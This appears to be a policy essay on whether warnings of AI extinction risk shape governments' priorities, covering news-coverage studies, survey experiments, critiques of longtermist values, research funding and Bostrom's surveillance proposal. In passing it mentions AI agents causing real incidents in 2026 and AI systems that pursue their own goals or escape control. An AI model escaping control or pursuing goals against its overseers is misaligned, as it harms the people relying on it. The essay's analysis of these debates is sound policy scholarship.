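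By 2026, reporters explaining politicians' interest in AI had an actual attack to describe. In October 2023, ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* ran under the line "Doom Is on the Agenda" and traced politicians' alarm to the one-sentence extinction statement, a prediction that hundreds of people had signed. LaCasse's September 2026 article on Congress and AI put autonomous cyber attacks in its headline and began with events that had already happened.

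Reporters covering the open letters of 2023 relied mostly on the signatories' reputations and the new chatbots. Those covering the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in the summer of 2026 could also write about the attack on Hugging Face. But much of what they knew about that summer's incidents came from the companies whose agents had caused them, whereas ProPublica's reporters had obtained and analysed court data themselves.

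These few articles are only examples, and a systematic count might show that talk of extinction was as common in 2026 as in 2023.

### What researchers found when they counted

The study by Allaham and colleagues is among the larger counts of AI news coverage, but it stops in October 2024. They searched for 40 AI-related terms in English-language news from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, starting in January 2022. After removing press releases and news aggregators, they had 178,172 links. They could download only 31,252 articles, or 17.5%, because the rest had disappeared or were behind a paywall or sign-up page. Their results therefore describe free news better than the subscription newspapers that many senior officials read.

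They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the articles that described some effect of AI, good or bad. It identified 20,935 such articles, or 67%. The researchers had also read a random sample of 300 articles themselves and found that 77% described an effect. The sample's margin of error is about five percentage points, so the model probably missed a few thousand articles. This matters most if it tended to miss one kind of risk more than another.

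Finally, the model sorted the harmful effects into categories from a risk list compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Overall, journalists wrote most about social, economic and environmental harm, such as lost jobs. This category made up a much smaller share of coverage in India and Israel than in the other four countries. In the United States, left-leaning outlets also emphasised it, while right-leaning outlets wrote most about criminals and other people who misuse AI. Officials who read only left-leaning outlets would get a different idea of the most urgent danger than those who read only right-leaning ones.

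The categories are too broad to show how often journalists wrote about extinction. One category covers AI systems that pursue their own goals and those that make mistakes, so it could include both a story about human extinction and one about a faulty chatbot.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), which examines opinion articles in Swedish newspapers, cites the researcher Nguyen's finding that 47% of articles mainly about AI explicitly discussed risks. This figure counts only risks, so it is not comparable to the 67% figure, which counts any effect, including good ones. The paper also cites work on English-language coverage of generative AI, in which business articles tended to be positive or neutral, while articles on security and regulation tended to be neutral or negative.

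None of these studies tested whether coverage changed what policymakers did. In a 2006 review of research on other subjects, the political scientists Stefaan Walgrave and Peter Van Aelst found contradictory results on how much the news media influence politicians' priorities. They expected coverage to affect speeches and parliamentary questions more easily than laws and budgets.

Clarke describes a possible case of press coverage influencing a policymaker. In April 2023 Hogarth wrote a widely read *Financial Times* article about the race to build "God-like AI", and in June the government put him in charge of its taskforce. She reported that his article and the two open letters fed a burst of coverage that prompted Sunak to say he was looking carefully at the risk. The order of events supports her account. But in the same weeks Sunak met the heads of the leading AI companies, and he could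 have used ChatGPT himself. To separate these influences, a researcher would need the advice that officials gave him before and after the articles appeared.

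## Do the warnings distort priorities, and who should judge them?

In June 2023, four weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Politico's sources made the same complaint that autumn. Critics also object that researchers present disputed moral views as risk analysis, and that a large enough danger can seem to justify any government action to prevent it.

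### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Ministers have limited time and money. An official who spends a week on AI systems that might escape control can't spend the same week on software that wrongly stops people's benefits. Some critics add that AI companies gain from the warnings, because talk of immensely powerful future systems advertises their products and draws attention away from complaints about current ones.

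*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides this objection into two causal claims, both of which a critic has to establish. The first is that talk of extinction produces some effect, such as more hype and investment. The second is that this effect draws attention away from present harms. The first claim is doubtful because the causation may run the other way. ChatGPT may have attracted the investment, and the faster AI development that followed may have made more people worry about extinction.

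Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first study recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

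Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines. The headlines were about existential threats from AI for one group, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation for another, and benefits for the third. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

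As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Contrary to the distraction argument, they mostly didn't lower concern about immediate harms.

| Judgement about immediate harms | Change in the first or second study | Change in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
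| Their likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occurred (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if all of them were false, about three or four would pass the usual 5% test by luck. After a correction for this, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly more than chance. The fall of 0.42 in the second study narrowly missed the cut-off, which hints at distraction, but the third study did not reproduce it. A calculation from the published figures suggests that the third study's results are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points. No other team is known to have repeated the experiments.

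The results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But people can rate every risk as worrying, whereas policymakers with a limited budget have to choose among them. Five headlines are also very few compared with years of news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

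British policy offers limited and mixed evidence about whether the warnings distort officials' priorities. Sunak's government put £100 million into a taskforce on frontier AI, but nobody can say whether the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination, to hospitals or to no specific purpose. The institute that grew out of the taskforce dropped bias from its remit in February 2025, when ministers were talking less about extinction, so something other than fear of extinction must have prompted that change. A proper test would compare staff time and spending on present harms before and after 2023, in countries that took up the warnings and countries that did not.

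Defenders of the warnings reply that governments can care about both short-term and long-term risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), written in answer to *Nature*, asks why people shouldn't worry about both, and about the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm existing AI systems do to society and politics can make other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle. For example, software that spreads false rumours about vaccines would make an engineered pandemic harder to stop.

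This reply works well for measures that serve both purposes, such as reporting incidents and auditing models. It is less useful to a minister who has one team of ten people and must decide what they should do first.

### Whose values are in the risk analysis?

Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at CSER when they wrote the best-known criticism of their own field. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that its founding papers rest on what they call a "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs:

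- *transhumanism*, that people should explore becoming beings with longer, richer and more capable lives
- *total utilitarianism*, that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, so that adding happy people makes the world better
- *strong longtermism*, that in some situations people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very distant future

Someone can hold all three beliefs and still analyse risk honestly, but Cremer and Kemp object that the beliefs are built into the definitions. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom counted it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survived but never reached "technological maturity", roughly the greatest physically possible control over nature. On that definition, a billion years of peaceful and equal life without major technical progress falls in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

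Ord later defined existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This sounds more neutral than Bostrom's definition, but someone still has to decide what counts as potential. Ord proposes making humanity safe first and then holding a "Long Reflection" on what to do with the future. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can tell which risks threaten humanity's potential until they know what that potential is. They find Bostrom's definition easier to argue with because he states his values openly. The vagueness also affects how Ord's estimate is reported. Journalists have often presented his one in six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, although it also includes permanent collapse and inescapable tyranny.

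Cremer and Kemp also think the hidden values influence policy advice. They point out that *The Precipice* and *Future Proof* recommended research to make advanced AI safe rather than a halt to building it, even though Ord rated AI the greatest danger. They suspect that people who hope technology will transform humanity are reluctant to stop it. That suspicion was fair in 2021 but is weaker now, because some of the most prominent warnings about extinction since 2023 have come from people who want a pause or a ban.

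As a remedy, they propose that researchers study the chance of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and from the question of which futures are desirable. They also propose that any recommendation on risk go through assemblies of ordinary citizens and win wider public approval before it becomes policy, since those citizens will bear the risk.

The best reply is that much of the case for precautions does not depend on any of the three beliefs. Cremer and Kemp accept that almost every moral theory condemns extinction, and Shulman and Thornley count only people now alive in their calculation. Ordinary methods of government also involve contested values. A Treasury discount rate of 3.5%, for example, reflects a view about how much later generations matter, and no citizens' assembly approved it. The objection therefore applies mainly to arguments that rank extinction far above every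 other disaster.

### Do other people see extinction as uniquely bad?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills most people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between the first two, but he saw it between the last two, because only extinction also prevents all later generations from existing.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked the British and American public and Oxford students a version of this question in which the middle outcome killed 80% of people. They also tried variations on the scenario. The figures show how many people found extinction uniquely bad, meaning they saw a greater difference between 80% and 100% dying than between no catastrophe and 80% dying.

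| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes alone | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Humanity, if it survives, enjoys a long and far better future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

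The percentages leave out participants who did not rank the three outcomes in the expected order, including a third of the students who saw the plain version.

The first row supports Cremer and Kemp, especially because Schubert and colleagues found that people who work on reducing existential risk did consistently see extinction as uniquely bad. The fourth row complicates this. A short reminder about later generations more than doubled the British figure, so many people may not have thought about them. But a majority of the public judged extinction uniquely bad only when told that the future would be better in every way, which nobody knows. The field's central moral claim seems to depend partly on optimism about the future, and an official could reasonably ask to see that assumption written down.

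In a follow-up, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked small samples in the United States and China how much priority they would give to preventing extinction. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant at 15%. The median American said the chance would have to be 30% for prevention to become governments' top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

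The framing of the question again strongly affected the answers. When Americans considered extinction by itself, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. When other respondents ranked it against seven everyday issues, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Polls that don't require a trade-off should therefore carry little weight. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence in July 2023, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates the next year, but neither group had to rank the risk against other priorities.

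Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities. They gave one group of Americans 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the likelihood of an event by its consequences. Afterwards, the group's median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among people who had no training, but the two groups' priorities did not differ. People's priorities may not rest on expected values at all. If so, a government can't resolve disagreements over priorities by explaining the arithmetic more clearly.

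The 2014 government volume that contained Beckstead and Ord's chapter also included one on "innovation democracy" by Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex. Stirling argued that societies choose among many possible directions for innovation, and that debates about how fast to go or how safe a product is leave out who chose the direction and why. He wanted wider public participation, and precaution where experts could not honestly reduce their uncertainty to a probability. This is compatible with Beckstead and Ord's request that officials look further ahead, but horizon scanning by a small team of specialists would not provide the participation Stirling wanted.

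### Who pays for the research?

Private donors have largely determined how fast the field has grown. By Cremer and Kemp's count in December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on possible risks from AI (not all of it on existential risk), $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for other projects on global catastrophic risk. The Future of Humanity Institute had received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million and sat on CSER's advisory board. Jaan Tallinn, another technology millionaire, helped found CSER.

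A donor can influence a field without dictating its conclusions, by funding people who already find one kind of question important. Officials looking for advice will then find more of those people. Relying on a few wealthy donors also makes a field's funding fragile. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed a large new fund for such work, and the fund collapsed along with the exchange that November.

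But governments had left most of this research undone, as public goods theory predicts, so without private money it often wouldn't have happened. Foundations also fund critics of the warnings. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on present harms, started in 2021 with grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others. The source of funding is a reason to check an argument more carefully and to want several kinds of funder, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

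### Could a large enough risk justify anything?

If extinction would be almost infinitely bad, a tiny chance of preventing it can outweigh a vaccine programme and, by the same reasoning, a civil liberty. Critics usually illustrate this worry with a 2019 paper by Nick Bostrom.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and punishment could not deter them, there would be thousands of attackers.

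Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes fundamentally. He counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of humanity dies or world output falls by more than half for over a decade. He argues that states currently can't reliably stop individuals from preparing an attack, that no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and that people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy everything if they could.

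He then describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones. Software watches the recordings and alerts officers, who can send a drone or the police. He suggests that the system would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output.

Bostrom's position is narrower than this description suggests. He calls the hypothesis an "open question", though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, and suggests limited steps such as background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA. He also says that comprehensive surveillance and strong global governance would protect against many kinds of black ball, and that this is a considerable reason in favour of them. But he warns that they could entrench a tyranny, and he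 "offers no judgment" on whether the reasons for them outweigh those against. The Panopticon is an illustration, as is his prediction that people would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocents for every real plotter after the loss of a few great cities. He does not recommend that policy.

Cremer and Kemp overstate Bostrom's view when they call extreme policing and surveillance his "preferred solution". They are more justified in saying that his paper was more than a thought experiment. It appeared in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, and in a 2021 article for the public, Bostrom told readers with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes in those areas "might be the only way" to make civilisation safe. He also argues that a surveillance system would take years to build, while a black ball might give only days of warning. Anyone who accepted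 this would have a reason to start building the system now, before anyone had shown that the danger was real. Bostrom raises the possibility of building it and leaving it mostly unused, and admits that this could make oppression more likely.

The scheme would also produce a huge number of false alarms. If one person in a million were a plotter, there would be 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people. Even if the software caught them all and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag about 8 million innocent people, or a thousand for every plotter.

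Cremer and Kemp worry more broadly about the "stomp reflex", their name for governments' habit of seizing emergency powers in response to threats. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 2001 attacks, and parts of it supported mass surveillance for years. Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for an existential threat, and the United States responded to them by letting one person order their use and keeping much about them secret. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters which found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, after accounting for the disasters' severity. This evidence is weaker, since a government may use extra powers because its response is already failing.

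Since 2014, governments have mostly answered these warnings with reports, voluntary promises and disclosure rules, and little they have done resembles the stomp reflex. The clearest exception is the British amendment of March 2026, which would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. This power is defensible if it expires quickly and Parliament and the courts can review its use.

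Early and limited precautions may also be the best protection against extreme ones. A country that screens DNA orders today is less likely to suffer an attack that leads people to demand that everyone wear a camera around their neck.

### Is the future as fixed as the warnings suggest?

Surveillance looks necessary only if nobody can stop the dangerous technology itself, and Cremer and Kemp think the field assumes too readily that nobody can. Their counterexample is weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and which a 1976 convention banned as a weapon. The ban seems to have held, but states can easily give up a weapon that never worked very well, and advanced AI is far more profitable than weather modification.

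*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) finds a similar fatalism throughout the AI debate by comparing three texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, warns that superintelligent AI will wipe out humanity unless governments can halt its development. The investor Marc Andreessen, in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", promises abundance if governments don't interfere. DAIR states in its research philosophy that technology should serve communities' needs and that people may refuse to build harmful systems.

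Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three are deterministic, because each treats the future as settled unless people adopt its own remedy. This is a useful warning to officials, who may hear only two or three extreme choices when many others exist. But the label is too broad. It would also apply to an engineer who warns that a river will flood a town unless the wall is raised, and that warning isn't fatalistic. One text per camp is also a small sample, and DAIR's explicit right of refusal doesn't fit the description well.

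Their alternative is pragmatism, which means judging policies by their observable results and adjusting them. This is good advice for benefit software or facial recognition. For a catastrophe that would leave nobody to adjust the policy, officials would have to rely on near misses and test results instead.

### Who should judge?

A decision about a dangerous technology involves a question of fact, how likely the harm is, and a question of value, how much risk people should accept and for what benefit. Specialists know more about how likely the harm is, but their training gives them no special authority on the question of value.

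**Expert panels** can examine evidence that only specialists understand, as the physicists did for the colliders and Bengio's panel does for AI, but the choice of members can bias them. The AI researchers' panel of 2009 included nobody who held the concerns it was assessing, while a panel of people who work on existential risk would lean just as far the other way. Publishing the members' disagreements along with the conclusion reduces the problem.

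Legislatures can make binding decisions, and voters can remove their members. California's lawmakers made a value judgment when they set the threshold for a catastrophe at 50 casualties. But legislators answer to people who can vote now, and companies can lobby them for years over a clause that most voters will never read.

Citizens' assemblies give randomly chosen people time, evidence and expert witnesses. Cremer and Kemp point to assemblies on climate change, which have recommended sweeping measures. In France, 150 citizens produced 149 proposals between October 2019 and June 2020. They wanted a law against ecocide, the mass destruction of nature, and Parliament passed a weaker version in 2021. An assembly can therefore influence policy, but it depends on politicians to act.

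In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier kinds of recombinant DNA research at its universities and asked a board of residents, most of them not scientists, to study the risks. The board heard from both sides for several months. In January 1977 it recommended letting the work go ahead with some safeguards beyond those of the NIH, and the council soon made its advice law. The residents didn't panic or obstruct the research, but the city manager had chosen them, so they were not a random sample.

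Courts are better at checking how officials reached a decision than at judging the danger. In 1984 an American judge stopped the University of California from releasing bacteria altered to protect crops from frost, because the NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects. The release went ahead three years later, after further review. The collider critics asked the courts to judge the danger itself, and in 2010 an appeal court held that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle them to sue. Under that rule, a court could hardly ever hear a case about an unprecedented risk before the harm occurred.

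Cremer and Kemp rest part of their case for democracy on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed mathematically that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. In that model, however, everyone can recognise a better answer when someone proposes it. With an unprecedented risk, nobody can check the answers, so the result supports large and varied groups less than it seems to.

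Specialists must also be heard for the more basic reason that no vote could have established whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the air, or whether weakened bacteria could survive in the human gut. The surveys also show that a short briefing easily changes what people say, so whoever briefs an assembly has great influence over it. Specialists who disagree with each other should therefore write the briefing together.

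Some evidence can't be shown to a public assembly. In the dispute over H5N1, the American advisory board initially opposed publishing the details that would have helped citizens judge the danger. Parliamentary committees can sometimes read such material in confidence, as the Lords committee did with the restricted version of the National Security Risk Assessment.
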